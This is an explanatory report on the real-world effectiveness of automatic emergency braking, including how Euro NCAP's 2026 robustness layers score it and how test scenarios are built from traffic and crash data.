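| Car hit the vehicle ahead (R) | 115,248 | 467,649 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind (C) | 364,432 | 618,350 |
| R/C | 0.316 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.42. Based on the raw counts, AEB therefore appears to prevent 58% of these crashes. After adjusting for differences in drivers, weather, roads, states and cars, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 50%.

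The correction partly accounts for the car's age, because newer models tend to crash less whatever their equipment. From model year 2020 on, so few cars lacked AEB that PARTS had almost no comparison group. It therefore measured the trend among cars without AEB from 2015 to 2019 and assumed that the trend continued, so the estimates for the newest cars are wrong if it didn't.

The method also gives a wrong estimate if the system changes how often the control crash happens. A car that brakes suddenly may give the driver behind too little time to stop, as in the simulated driving competition described earlier. If a system prevented no relevant crashes but made impacts from behind 10% more common, the formula would give a 9% reduction in relevant crashes (1 − 1/1.1).

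A later PARTS study used the cars' actual mileage to estimate that AEB prevents 50% of rear-end crashes, compared with 48% by the crash-based method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. If AEB had made impacts from behind much more common, the crash-based estimate should have been clearly higher than the mileage-based one.

### Rear-end crashes

Preventing half of all rear-end crashes is a large success, and the system has improved. PARTS estimated a 46% reduction in these crashes for model years 2015 to 2017 and a 52% reduction for 2021 to 2023. For rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, NHTSA reports a 55% reduction, approaching 60% in newer models.

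Fixed tests helped bring this about. In 2015 ANCAP, Euro NCAP's counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, announced that low-speed AEB had cut rear-end crashes by 38% in data from Australia and five European countries. Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP said the result supported its decision to make AEB a key discriminator in its ratings, according to Autocar Professional's *Euro NCAP & ANCAP studies confirm effectiveness of low speed AEB*. Ratings can also quickly change what carmakers fit. In 2019 IIHS made a good result in its daytime pedestrian test a condition of its safety awards. Three in five of the vehicles it tested offered pedestrian AEB then, and nearly nine in ten did two years later.

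AEB built to pass the IIHS test evidently also helps in conditions the test doesn't cover. The original test with a car ahead went no faster than 25 mph (40 km/h) and represented only a small fraction of the rear-end crashes that AEB is meant to address, but IIHS found that the systems prevent crashes at higher speeds too.

AEB is less effective in conditions unlike those of the test. IIHS's *Autobrake is good, but it could be better* (2019) describes the situation that both the systems and the rating covered as two passenger vehicles in line on a dry road at low speed. PARTS found AEB less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on curves and at intersections. It also found AEB less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck, although the numbers for these vehicles were small. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the software had learned best what makers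 tested most, but wet tyres and late cut-ins at intersections would reduce the benefit of even a system with perfect perception.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

The results for pedestrians are much weaker. PARTS estimated that pedestrian AEB prevents 9% of frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, with an interval from 3 to 14%. This estimate counts only crashes with at least a possible injury and leaves out reversing cars. Vehicles with the system had 4,168 relevant crashes and 290,485 control crashes, while those without it had 12,883 and 660,072. These raw counts would give a 26% reduction, so the corrections removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit. For rear-end crashes, they removed less than a sixth.

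*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) estimates that AEB prevents about 20% of crashes with pedestrians and about 20% of crashes with cyclists, give or take 10 percentage points. It used Swedish injury crashes from 2012 to 2022, including 2,160 with pedestrians, 3,374 with cyclists and 5,738 control crashes. The estimate is based on raw counts and doesn't correct for the age of the car or the driver. The American figure of 9% would also be much higher without corrections, so the difference is no reason to think that the Swedish cars brake better.

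Cicchino's earlier estimate for American cars from model years 2017 to 2020 was 27%, based on nearly 1,500 crashes. About 650 of the reports had enough detail to separate the conditions. IIHS gives the results:

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Artificial light at dawn, at dusk or at night | 33% |
| Darkness without street lighting | none |
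| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 or 35 mph (48 or 56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | none |
| Car turning | none |

The finding on darkness matters most, because three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. Track tests showed the same pattern. When the institute ran eight small SUVs through its usual pedestrian test in full darkness, most did worse than by day, especially with dipped headlights. The exception was a Volkswagen with a radar-only system, which did as well in the dark as in daylight but had the worst daylight result of the eight.

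Later studies haven't settled whether newer systems do better at night. Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, in *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems*, also found no reduction in crash risk in darkness in Sweden. Two years later, with more data, the same researchers estimated a 17% reduction for pedestrians in darkness, plus or minus 18 percentage points. Better sensors may explain the change, as Amin and colleagues suggest, but the interval includes both zero and the 20% reduction they found in daylight, and they did not separate lit roads from unlit ones. PARTS identified no difference by light for pedestrian AEB, but warns that it may have had too few crashes to detect one.

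Estimates for smaller groups of crashes are even less certain. In the Swedish data, pedestrian AEB appeared to prevent 34% of crashes in rain, fog or snow but only 17% in good visibility. Bad weather is unlikely to help a camera, and the margins of error (21 and 12 points) are wide enough for chance to explain the difference.

### Do cars with better scores crash less?

To find out whether test scores predict crashes, researchers have to compare the crash rates of cars that scored well and cars that scored badly. An average benefit from automatic emergency braking (AEB) isn't enough evidence, because even a meaningless test could lead carmakers to fit a useful system.

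PARTS compared real rear-end crashes with results from NHTSA's rating programme for model years 2018 to 2023. In one group of tests, the driver brakes too weakly and the car has to add force. In another test, the car approaches at 45 mph (72 km/h) behind a vehicle doing 20 mph (32 km/h) and has to brake by itself. For both kinds of test, AEB prevented a smaller share of real crashes in models that had not met the requirements, so failing on the track gives some indication of how AEB performs on the road.

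It is harder to judge how much information the test results carry about crashes. The makers ran the tests, and NHTSA verified only a selection. PARTS counted a model as failing if even one version of it failed, which mixes good systems with bad ones and probably hides part of the difference between passing and failing models. On the other hand, weight could have exaggerated that difference if heavy models failed more often, because AEB was about 4% less effective for every extra 1,000 pounds (450 kg) and PARTS examined only one characteristic at a time. Models with no test result on file did better than average, which also doesn't fit a simple ranking by score, but PARTS advises caution because some results may be missing for clerical reasons.

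A test also stops distinguishing between cars once they all pass it. IIHS (2025) reports that it dropped its original test, which used a car ahead as the target, at the end of 2022 because every vehicle it tested was earning the top rating. The harder replacement uses higher speeds and several kinds of target. Some new models did well in it, but others, including the Audi Q7 and Nissan Altima, were rated poor.

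PARTS made no such comparison for pedestrian AEB, which NHTSA's ratings did not yet cover. IIHS's tests suggest that a daytime score would have been a bad guide to performance at night. Of the 12 vehicles that earned a basic rating or no credit in its first night-time ratings, eight had earned one of the top two ratings in the daytime test, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. The daytime test may still have been valid for daylight, where Cicchino found a benefit, but buyers could easily assume its result applied to all conditions.

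Older safety ratings have a better record of predicting crash outcomes on the road. Amin and colleagues cite studies in which cars with high scores in Euro NCAP's pedestrian protection tests also did less harm to the people they hit, particularly on slower roads. Those tests measure how hard the front of the car is, a mechanical property, so a few fixed impacts reveal a good deal about other impacts.

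### Why so many pedestrian crashes remain

Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP thinks that the tests overstate how well cars perform on the road. In an interview for Connected Automated Driving's *How SAFE-UP research supports Euro NCAP’s future vehicle safety assessment*, he said that the share of dangerous situations in which AEB brakes is high on average on the track but low on the road, and that accident data suggested a "substantial gap". He wanted to know how surroundings and the car's motion before a collision affect perception.

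Accidents in which AEB did not trigger are weak evidence for the size of any gap, because accident files leave out the crashes that AEB prevented. If AEB prevented 900 of 1,000 collisions, the files would contain only the other 100, and the system would look useless in nearly all of them. The effectiveness studies avoid this problem by estimating the number of prevented crashes, and their low figures for pedestrians support Palao better than the accident files do.

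Amin and colleagues found that, among people treated in hospital after being struck, 12.3% of those hit by a car with pedestrian AEB had serious injuries, compared with 11.9% of those hit by a car without it. If AEB had often braked too late to prevent a collision, it would still have slowed the car, and the injuries should have been milder. They therefore suggest that the systems worked very well in a fifth of the potential crashes and did nothing in the rest. They also write that current regulatory and consumer tests do not seem valid for real-life situations.

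The injury data are too sparse to support that interpretation. Only 138 of the patients had been hit by a car with pedestrian AEB, and 17 of them had serious injuries. The true share with serious injuries could be as low as 7%, which would mean that AEB had cut the risk of serious injury by about 40%. The Swedish register also includes only crashes in which somebody was hurt. If AEB slowed a car enough to leave the pedestrian unharmed, the crash would be missing from the register and would count as prevented.

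Even if AEB did nothing in four fifths of these crashes, perception may not be the reason. Suppose a quarter of pedestrian crashes resemble the track test, with a visible person, a moderate speed and a driver who does nothing. If AEB prevents 80% of these and none of the others, it prevents 20% overall. A system that fails to detect four in five pedestrians in all situations also prevents 20%. The two systems would need very different repairs, but their crash totals would be the same.

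AEB might not act, or might act too late, in the other three quarters for several plausible reasons. The car may be travelling faster than the system can handle, which would fit Cicchino's result for fast roads. A person may step out too late for any brake to stop the car in time. Drivers can also switch AEB off or override it. Failures in the dark more directly suggest a perception problem, as they did in AAA's track tests.

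Attentive drivers avoid most easy emergencies themselves, so the situations that end in a crash are harder on average than those a tester would think of first. A car whose automatic emergency braking stops for the test dummy nine times in ten could therefore prevent far fewer than nine in ten crashes, even if nobody tuned it to the test.

### What a crash report leaves out

Police can record that it was dark and raining, but their reports seldom give the car's actual speed and don't include the list of objects that the software produced in the last two seconds before the crash. Clothing and background affected the results on the track, but researchers can't study their effect in crash databases that don't record them. PARTS did not know whether AEB was switched on at the time of a crash or whether it had braked.

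Some cars now store better evidence, in the form of camera images from just before a crash. Petersson and colleagues had access to such images from 33 pedestrian crashes involving Volvo cars. Such images could show that a signpost stood behind the pedestrian. To establish that the signpost caused the software to miss the pedestrian, an engineer would still have to run the images through the car's software with and without the signpost.

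Crash data also accumulate slowly, and each car model has few crashes. The PARTS study, which uses one of the largest datasets in the world, has 4,168 pedestrian crashes of cars with the system and covers 168 models, an average of about 25 crashes per model. Chance alone can move a count of 25 up or down by 40%, so the data can't rank individual models on pedestrian braking. Combining several years of crashes would help, but the software may change in the meantime.

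PARTS analysed crashes up to September 2023, none involving a car newer than the 2023 model year. Its equipment records describe each car as it left the factory, so they don't show whether the maker later updated the software. When IIHS published Cicchino's results, its head of active safety testing said that the systems with the best night-time performance on the track were still too new to appear in the crash data. Tests are therefore a buyer's only evidence of how this year's software responds to a pedestrian.

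## Euro NCAP's controlled variations since 2026

In January 2026 Euro NCAP added to its rating some of the small changes that its laboratories had tried on four cars. The new scheme scores a car out of 100 in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each star level requires a minimum score in every stage.

Euro NCAP assesses automatic emergency braking under crash avoidance, where it has added test speeds and impact points. It has also added robustness layers, each of which changes one other aspect of a standard run. Palao and colleagues describe the aim as rewarding consistent behaviour across a range of conditions instead of peak performance at one point.

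### A grid for the braking car

The old test with a braking car ahead had four cases, which differed only in the gap between the cars and how hard the front car braked. The 77 cells in Euro NCAP's current protocol combine eleven speeds (30 to 130 km/h, the same for both cars) with seven sideways alignments. At an impact point of 50%, the cars are in line. At −25% or 125%, the centre of the front car is a quarter of a car's width outside the side of the test car, so only about a quarter of the test car's front would hit it.

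All 77 cells use a gap of 1.0 second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the two parameters that the old test varied. The grid covers a much wider range of speeds and overlaps than the old test, and variations in gap and deceleration are now robustness layers.

The routine draw leaves out the 21 cells above 100 km/h, as it does the head-on tests, so the manufacturer has to support any claim there with its own evidence.

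In the other cells, the three random checks of the standard range are just enough to keep makers from gaining, on average, by making false claims. If a car does well in all but one of the range's N cells, and the maker claims green for that cell when it would score red, the false claim adds 1/N to the score. The crew has a 3/N chance of drawing that cell, and failing one of the three checks lowers the score by a third, so the average loss is also 1/N. Claiming green for a yellow cell is much less worthwhile, since the maker gains a quarter as much and risks the same penalty.

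### Changes the crew can drive

The table shows what one group of layers, "decision and control", changes in two scenarios.

| What changes | Braking car ahead | Adult crossing from the near side |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | a person steers and accelerates instead of the robots | the same |
| Speed of the target | not used | 3 or 8 km/h instead of 5 |
| Braking of the target | 2 or 6 m/s² instead of 4 | not used |
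| Starting position | 0.5 or 1.5 seconds ahead instead of 1.0 | 3 metres from the middle of the car's path instead of 4 |
| Direction of the target | not used | turned by 10 degrees one way or 20 the other |

The driver layer is the least tightly controlled. In the crossing test, the robots hand control to the driver at a time to collision of 4 seconds. The driver must then drive in a relaxed way without watching the dummy, and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to it. If the car ends up at an impact point that isn't in the grid, the crew compares the result with the nearest cell.

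Some of these small changes greatly reduce the time a car has to respond. In this example, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and reach their full deceleration instantly, and the test car can brake at 9 m/s². In the standard test, it can wait 2.0 seconds after the front car starts braking and still avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the test car has 1.4 seconds. Halving the gap to 0.5 seconds has the same effect. If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s², the test car has 3.3 seconds, and the test becomes easy.

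As with the grid, the carmaker predicts how the car will do with each layer. For the driver layer, it explains which steering and pedal movements override the system. Euro NCAP then draws one of the claimed layers for each scenario, and the crew applies it to all the spot checks in the standard range. If the car does worse than the rules allow, the layer fails. The crew then repeats that test and drives the remaining checks without the layer, so its failure doesn't lower the score for the standard range. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, fails in all scenarios with that kind of road user.

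The permitted drop in performance depends on the variation. When the dummy walks at 3 km/h or approaches at an angle, the car must match the colour it would earn in the standard test. When the dummy walks at 8 km/h or starts a metre closer, any colour except red is enough. In a run at 60 km/h, a car that stops for a dummy walking at 5 km/h could therefore hit one walking at 8 km/h while still travelling at 30 km/h, and keep the layer.

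There is a physical reason for some leniency. At 50 km/h and an impact point of 25%, the faster dummy is 1.7 metres outside the car's path when the brakes have to trigger, compared with 0.9 metres for the ordinary one, and many pedestrians that far away are about to stop at the kerb. But the layers are meant to show how much performance a car loses, and a criterion this loose can't distinguish a small loss from a nearly total one.

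### Changes the maker vouches for

The other group, "perception", has eight layers: a different type of target (a van instead of a car, or an electric scooter instead of a bicycle), a different appearance, bad weather, darkness, low sun, glare from headlights, clutter and changed obstructions. For these layers, the carmaker mostly supplies its own evidence from real driving.

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has spaces for the kilometres driven, the shares driven in town, at night and in snow, the detection rate and the rate of false braking. A maker may leave a field blank if it doesn't have the figure or considers it commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP sets no minimum detection rate and does not compare makers' figures. It wants to know whether the maker has made reasonable efforts to validate the system, and it accepts some loss of performance as long as the function doesn't become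 completely unavailable.

For each layer and each kind of road user, the maker also submits at least three clips, 3 to 5 seconds long, in which the system classifies the road user correctly. Even three successes in randomly chosen situations would be consistent with a failure rate of 63%. Because the maker chooses the clips, they show only that the system can classify correctly. They don't show whether it brakes, but the maker declares that the system uses the same collision-avoidance strategy in these conditions as in the standard test.

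The reflective clothes that some cars failed to handle in tests by AAA, IIHS and ADAC belong to the appearance layer. A working draft of the scheme, which Palao and colleagues reproduce, gave reflective and dark clothing as examples. The final protocol mentions colour, accessories and shape. A maker whose system fails to detect road workers at night could probably still claim the layer with clips of people in other unusual clothes.

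Euro NCAP can ask a laboratory to check some perception layers on the track, namely darkness, headlight glare, clutter and obstructions. The protocol does not provide for track checks of appearance, weather or low sun.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes nine clutter set-ups for the near-side adult crossing. In one, the crew parks a dark SUV with its rear 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the line the dummy walks along and its side 1.0 metre from the side of the test car's path. The dummy starts 4 metres from the middle of the car's path, reaches 5 km/h within the first metre and is due to meet the car at 25% of the car's width. Nothing hides the dummy, but the track behind it is no longer empty. If the car and the SUV are each about 1.8 metres wide, the dummy appears to the camera against dark bodywork for most of its walk, roughly until a car doing 50 km/h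 has to start braking.

In the other eight set-ups, the crew places one of the following on the near side of the dummy's path, usually 1.0 to 1.5 metres from it: a standing pedestrian, a rubbish bin or electrical cabinet, two parked bicycles, four bollards, a pair of low signs, or a pole 7, 12 or 23 cm thick. All are common on streets, and the dimensions are exact enough for two laboratories to build the same scene.

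### What a fragile car loses

Frontal collisions are worth 60 points: 48 for the standard range, 6 for the extended range and 6 for the layers. A car can earn layer points in a scenario only if it scores at least half the points available in that scenario's standard range. The layers that apply to a scenario share its layer points equally. Ten layers apply to the near-side crossing, and the crew can draw four of them. Nine apply to the test with a braking car ahead, and the crew can draw three. Those nine share 0.2 points, so each is worth about 0.02 points.

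Across all scenarios, the decision and control layers total about 1.7 of the 60 points. The perception layers, which depend mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence, total about 4.3.

Suppose three hypothetical cars each earn 90% of the points in the standard range and 75% in the extended range. The first passes every layer. The second fails every layer that the crew could draw, but its maker submits acceptable evidence for all the others. The third car's maker claims no layers.

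| | Copes with every layer | Fails every decision and control layer | Claims no layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range (48) | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Extended range (6) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Robustness layers (6) | 6.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Total (60) | 53.7 | 52.0 | 47.7 |

The middle car loses 1.7 points because it brakes badly whenever the target moves a little differently. It would probably lose less in practice, because the crew tests only one layer per scenario and a maker can claim a layer that the crew doesn't select. An engineer with a limited budget would do better to turn a few yellow cells in the standard range green.

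### How far the variations reach

The new scheme makes it harder to tune a car to the test, because the crew may draw any of dozens of combinations of speed and overlap. If a car performs well over the whole grid, its system has probably learned to brake for cars across a range of speeds and offsets. It may not have learned anything about cars that differ from the target, since every test uses the same soft dummy on the same kind of empty track.

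The variations are fixed and public. The faster dummy always walks at 8 km/h, and all nine clutter scenes for the near-side crossing use an impact point of 25%. Runs are not drawn at random, so none is specified at, for example, 47 km/h with an impact point of 35%, although the driver layer might produce something similar by accident. A maker with a track and a few poles can rehearse every scene on the list. That may not be a bad thing, because a car developed using scenes with bins, bollards and bicycles is better prepared for a street than one developed without them, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of how the car would perform in scenes that are not on the list.

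The crew also applies only one layer at a time, so the tests can't detect interactions like the one between the reflective jacket and the street lighting in the IIHS experiment. The ten layers of the near-side crossing can form 45 pairs, and the scheme doesn't require testing any of them.

The points also do not depend on how often a condition occurs. In the near-side crossing, rain and glare from a stationary car's headlights each count for a tenth of the layer points. This is reasonable in a checklist, but it means nobody can convert the score into a failure probability. A car with 80% of the layer points might fail in one dangerous situation out of fifty or one out of three, depending on which layers it lacks and where its owner drives.

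Makers may also link automatic braking to a camera that monitors the driver. If the driver is attentive, the system may warn later, and in the extended range it may do nothing. Testers assess such cars with a driver whom the system classifies as distracted, or with the camera covered. The camera link spares attentive drivers some needless braking, but their car may react later than its score suggests.

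Palao and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the programme isn't fully independent where it relies on carmakers' data, and they call that reliance a transitional measure. They also accept that a car can earn a moderate to good rating by doing well in the standard tests even if it performs poorly when the scenarios vary. They expect later versions of the programme to give robustness more weight.

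They defend the gradual approach on grounds of repeatability, cost and fair notice to the industry. Repeatability is a good reason to leave fog and low sun out of track tests, but a poor reason to leave out clothing. Perez and colleagues' doubt about altered dummies is a better reason, though ADAC, which employs one of Palao's co-authors, still ran clothing tests in the same year.

AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,200 test variations for driver assistance, up from about 600 in the previous scheme, and describes track time as the main bottleneck. A scenario that used to take a handful of runs can now take dozens, because the maker needs its own test results before it can make its predictions. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and benefits if everyone needs to test faster, but the doubling is plausible given the size of the grids.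 Makers do most of the extra testing. Their engineers have to explore the whole grid while the official laboratory drives a few cells of it, so the scheme probably causes far more testing than the laboratory's spot checks alone.

### The first ratings

Euro NCAP published the first two ratings under the new rules on 8 July 2026 and more in the autumn. The last round of the year was on 18 November, according to Virgilio's *Euro NCAP, pioggia di 5 stelle per la sicurezza* (2026). Nine of the ten cars in that round earned five stars. Some of the results from July, September and November follow.

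| Car | Crash avoidance | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 7GT | 89% | 5 |
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 87% | 5 |
| BMW iX3 | 83% | 5 |
| Cupra Raval, with optional safety pack | 77% | 5 |
| Geely E2 | 72% | 5 |
| Kia Seltos | 71% | 5 |
| Cupra Raval, standard equipment | 66% | 4 |
| Nissan Leaf | 58% | 4 |

The scores are well spread out, so the tests distinguish between cars, but the star ratings don't show most of the spread. Euro NCAP (2026) gave the Geely five stars even though it describes the car's automatic braking as good in some scenarios and poor in others. Missing equipment explains part of the differences between cars. ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026) attributes the Leaf's lower rating partly to its lack of standard front corner radars, a simpler cause than a network that mistakes cones for something else.

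The many five-star results are also partly due to the timetable. Gemelli (2026), in *Nouveaux tests Euro NCAP 2026*, reports that Euro NCAP is easing the transition during the first two years to avoid penalizing models designed under the old rules. The requirements for five stars rise in 2027, and by November the GLE was the only car tested in 2026 that already met them, according to Virgilio.

It is hard to tell from Euro NCAP's results page for the iX3 how much the layers contributed. The page gives one percentage for each group of scenarios, including 90% for rear-end and head-on collisions, 48% for vehicles crossing at a junction, and 92% for crossing pedestrians and cyclists. The last group is worth 10 points, of which 8 come from the standard range, 1 from the extended range and 1 from the layers. A car could reach 92% by passing every layer and losing points in a few cells of the grid.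 It could also reach 92% with a perfect grid and the maker's own evidence for the perception layers, without passing any layer that the crew can draw. A buyer can't tell from the 92% whether the car still brakes when the pedestrian walks a little faster.

### Two thousand kilometres of road signs

European law has required new types of car to have speed assistance since 2022. For one part of the new rating, Euro NCAP now drives each car on public roads to see whether it shows the right speed limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, welcomes this in *Euro NCAP* (2026) as the first independent check of these systems away from the test track.

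The iX3 identified the speed limit correctly in 86% of cases over about 2,000 km in Italy, France, Germany and Austria, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). Those cases covered 97% of the distance. The failure rate was therefore 14% by number of signs but 3% by distance, so the mistakes must have been mostly on short stretches. The Zeekr was correct in 79% of cases and for 89% of the distance, but its route went through Spain and France, so some of the difference between the two cars may be due to the signs.

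Unlike any track test, the road trip leaves the signs, the light and the background to chance. It can't test emergency braking in the same way, because an ordinary driver will probably meet no emergency in 2,000 km. The trip could reveal needless braking, but only if it is frequent. Even if a car never brakes needlessly in 2,000 km, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about one false activation every 670 km, which owners would find intolerable.

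### Declared ranges from 2029

Euro NCAP wants to move away from isolated test points in the next version of the scheme, planned for 2029. Palao and colleagues describe an assessment in which the carmaker declares the range of conditions, such as speeds, impact points and angles, in which its system works, and Euro NCAP evaluates the car across all combinations within that range. Testers could then add darkness or bad weather. Euro NCAP would also add robustness layers to the low-speed tests, such as pulling out at a junction, where it has so far only widened the grids.

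A declared range would cover the values between grid cells, since 47 km/h and 35% would be as likely to be tested as any round number. If the crew drew its test points at random, the results would also set an upper bound on the share of the range in which the car fails, though after five runs without a failure that bound would still be 45%.

Track tests alone can't cover much more variation, because the combinations multiply. The daytime near-side crossing has 30 cells. With three walking speeds, three directions, two starting positions and ten backgrounds (the nine clutter scenes and an empty track), there would be 5,400 concrete scenarios, even without varying the dummy's clothes. Palao and colleagues therefore expect to rely more on simulation and driving on real roads, and to borrow methods from the developers of self-driving cars. They add that this is more urgent because carmakers are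 likely to use learned software for driving decisions as well as perception, and its behaviour may change with every update.

Other programmes are also starting to vary their test conditions. Australia's ANCAP has widened its crash-avoidance tests to more kinds of light and weather for 2026 to 2028, according to AFMA's *BMW iX3 earns five star safety rating under new ANCAP criteria*. In Euro NCAP's working draft, the variation with headlight glare from a car in the next lane is labelled JNCAP, the name of Japan's programme. Regulators still mostly set minimum requirements at fixed test points, except in the UN rule for lorries and buses.

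## Building test scenarios from recorded traffic and crashes

A track crew could try thousands of variations, some common on real streets and others very rare. Engineers study recordings of real traffic and crashes to find out which are which. Some of the street furniture in Euro NCAP's clutter scenes comes from one such study, the Swedish VERDAS project.

### From a recording to a test

Suppose a camera records traffic at a pedestrian crossing for a week. Software turns the film into tracks, which give the position of every car and pedestrian several times a second. It then searches the tracks for stretches that match a description, such as a person crossing while a car approaches. For each match, it calculates a few parameters, such as the car's speed, the person's walking speed and the angle at which they cross. Engineers fit a probability distribution to these values to describe how common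 each combination is. They then choose combinations from the distribution and run them on a test track or in a simulator.

Most of these steps lose information. If the description requires a complete crossing, the search skips a pedestrian who turns back halfway. If the only speed parameter is an average, a person who hesitates and then runs can look the same as one who walks steadily.

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, defined as functional, logical and concrete. A pedestrian crossing might look like this at each level:

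| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional (words) | An adult crosses a town street from the near side as a car approaches. |
| Logical (ranges) | Car speed 10 to 60 km/h, walking speed 3 to 8 km/h, direction up to 20 degrees off the perpendicular, impact point 10 to 90% |
| Concrete (single values) | Car speed 40 km/h, walking speed 5 km/h, direction perpendicular, impact point 25% |

Experts can discuss a functional scenario, but a test crew needs a concrete scenario to run. The logical scenario is the level between these two, and it defines the scenario space through ranges of parameter values. Menzel and colleagues treat the probability of each value and the correlations between parameters as optional parts of a logical scenario. Euro NCAP's grids, for example, have ranges but no probabilities.

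### What VERDAS found

Petersson and colleagues drew on seven sources for VERDAS. Six cover crashes: an in-depth German study of injury crashes, claims from two Swedish insurance sources, data on Swedish fatal crashes, Swedish police reports, and camera images from Volvo cars. The seventh contains traffic measurements from two crossings, one in Viken, Norway, and one in central Stockholm.

The car was going straight and the person was crossing its path in 52% of the German pedestrian crashes and 53% of those in the main set of insurance claims. The shares were higher among fatal crashes, at 63% and 68%. These figures support Euro NCAP's emphasis on crossing tests, but reversing cars caused about one crash in six, and discussions of automatic braking rarely mention them.

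The paths pedestrians take are less like the test. In Euro NCAP's standard near-side crossing, the dummy walks at right angles to the car's path. At the Viken crossing, where the researchers tracked 2,199 pedestrians, many people took a short cut, stepping onto the road well outside the painted lines and heading diagonally towards the middle of the crossing. Those coming from one side walked straighter because a pavement there lines up with the crossing. The spread of angles therefore depends partly on where the pavements are, so data from one Norwegian junction can't show the spread for the whole of Europe.

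In the Stockholm measurements, people slowed down as they approached the road, sped up just before stepping onto it, and then crossed at a fairly constant pace, 90% of them at 4.5 to 6.5 km/h. The median was about 6 km/h when a car gave way and 5.5 km/h when the pedestrian had let the car go first. A few people ran across in front of a car at up to 8 km/h. The dummy's 5 km/h is within the normal range but below both medians.

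A more important difference is how pedestrians accelerate at the kerb. The standard dummy reaches full speed within its first metre and has walked steadily for about 1.5 seconds by the time it enters the car's path, which gives the software time to measure its speed. A real pedestrian may still be speeding up when the software has to decide whether to brake, in which case an estimate based on the last second will be too low. In the earlier example at 50 km/h, an estimate of 3 km/h instead of 5 was enough to prevent braking.

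Both sites were marked crossings, but 62% of straight-crossing crashes in the German data and 34% in the Swedish claims happened where there was no designated crossing. People who cross in the middle of a block may walk quite differently from those who use marked crossings.

Petersson and colleagues also examined 140 straight-crossing crashes one by one, using photographs, maps, witness statements and camera images. Adding up their six sets of cases gives these totals:

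| Found at the crash site | Cases (of 140) |
|---|---|
| Posts, fences, bins or other street furniture | 124 |
| Several posts on the side the pedestrian came from | 99 |
| Something blocking the view of the pedestrian | 67 |
| Other pedestrians or cyclists within 7 metres | 16 |

Very few of these places looked like a test track. Moving or temporarily stopped vehicles blocked the view in 32 cases and parked vehicles in only 12, whereas in the usual test a child comes out from behind parked cars. A pedestrian walking out between queuing cars in the next lane is a common hazard that the older protocols did not cover.

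The table doesn't show that posts cause crashes. Most town streets have posts, and so do most places where nobody gets hit. Finding out whether posts make a car's software less reliable would require the same counts for crossings where the car braked in time. The researchers did not choose the 140 cases at random, and they present them as a source of hypotheses. The counts do justify putting posts in a test, because a car has to cope with them on ordinary streets.

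A second project, on cyclists, ended in October 2026 and has contributed scenarios to the current protocol, according to *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. A third project will review all types of crash for Euro NCAP's 2029 update, because relevant scenarios are expected to be missing even after the 2026 changes, according to Vinnova's *verification methods for robust driver assist system performance 3 (VERDAS 3)*.

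### What each source leaves out

Naturalistic data are recordings of ordinary, unstaged traffic. They are good evidence of how people normally walk and drive, but they contain few emergencies. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) uses SHRP 2, an American study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with recording equipment. Its 34.5 million miles include about 7,000 near-crashes, or one for every 4,900 miles (7,900 km). Volunteers may also differ from other drivers. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that SHRP 2 has too many young and old drivers.

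Crash records leave out emergencies that ended without a collision, so people who walk slowly and in plain view will be rare in them however often they cross. The VERDAS data are consistent with this. Pedestrians in the reconstructed German crashes moved at 7 km/h on average, compared with 5.3 km/h at the middle of the Stockholm crossing and 5.7 km/h at the Viken crossing. Tests built from the traffic measurements alone would include too few runners, but relying only on the crashes would overestimate how often people run.

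Some kinds of crash are also more likely than others to enter a database, so researchers weight the cases to correct for this. If severe crashes make up 80% of a sample but only 20% of all crashes, each severe crash counts as a quarter of a case and each mild one as four. In the German data, weighting lowered the share of straight crossings from 69% to 52% and raised that of reversing cars from 7% to 17%.

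Weights can't make up for cases that are missing from the data. Two of the databases used in *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) contain only severe crashes, so its milder cases have to come from other sources. Near-crashes can help fill other gaps, because a near-crash often differs from a crash only in how quickly the driver behind reacted. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics* therefore adds near-crashes that resemble recorded crashes, and adjusts the weights so that these additions don't skew the dataset as a whole.

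Many crash reports are also hard to turn into tests. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 American reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. They removed reports with redacted descriptions or with manoeuvres that their simulator couldn't easily reproduce. That left 235 reports, 214 of them about crashes at intersections. They used a language model to turn the written descriptions into simulated scenes, which preserved details such as roadworks that a fixed template leaves out. However, the model replaced events that the simulator couldn't recreate with plausible alternatives, so the scenes are partly invented.

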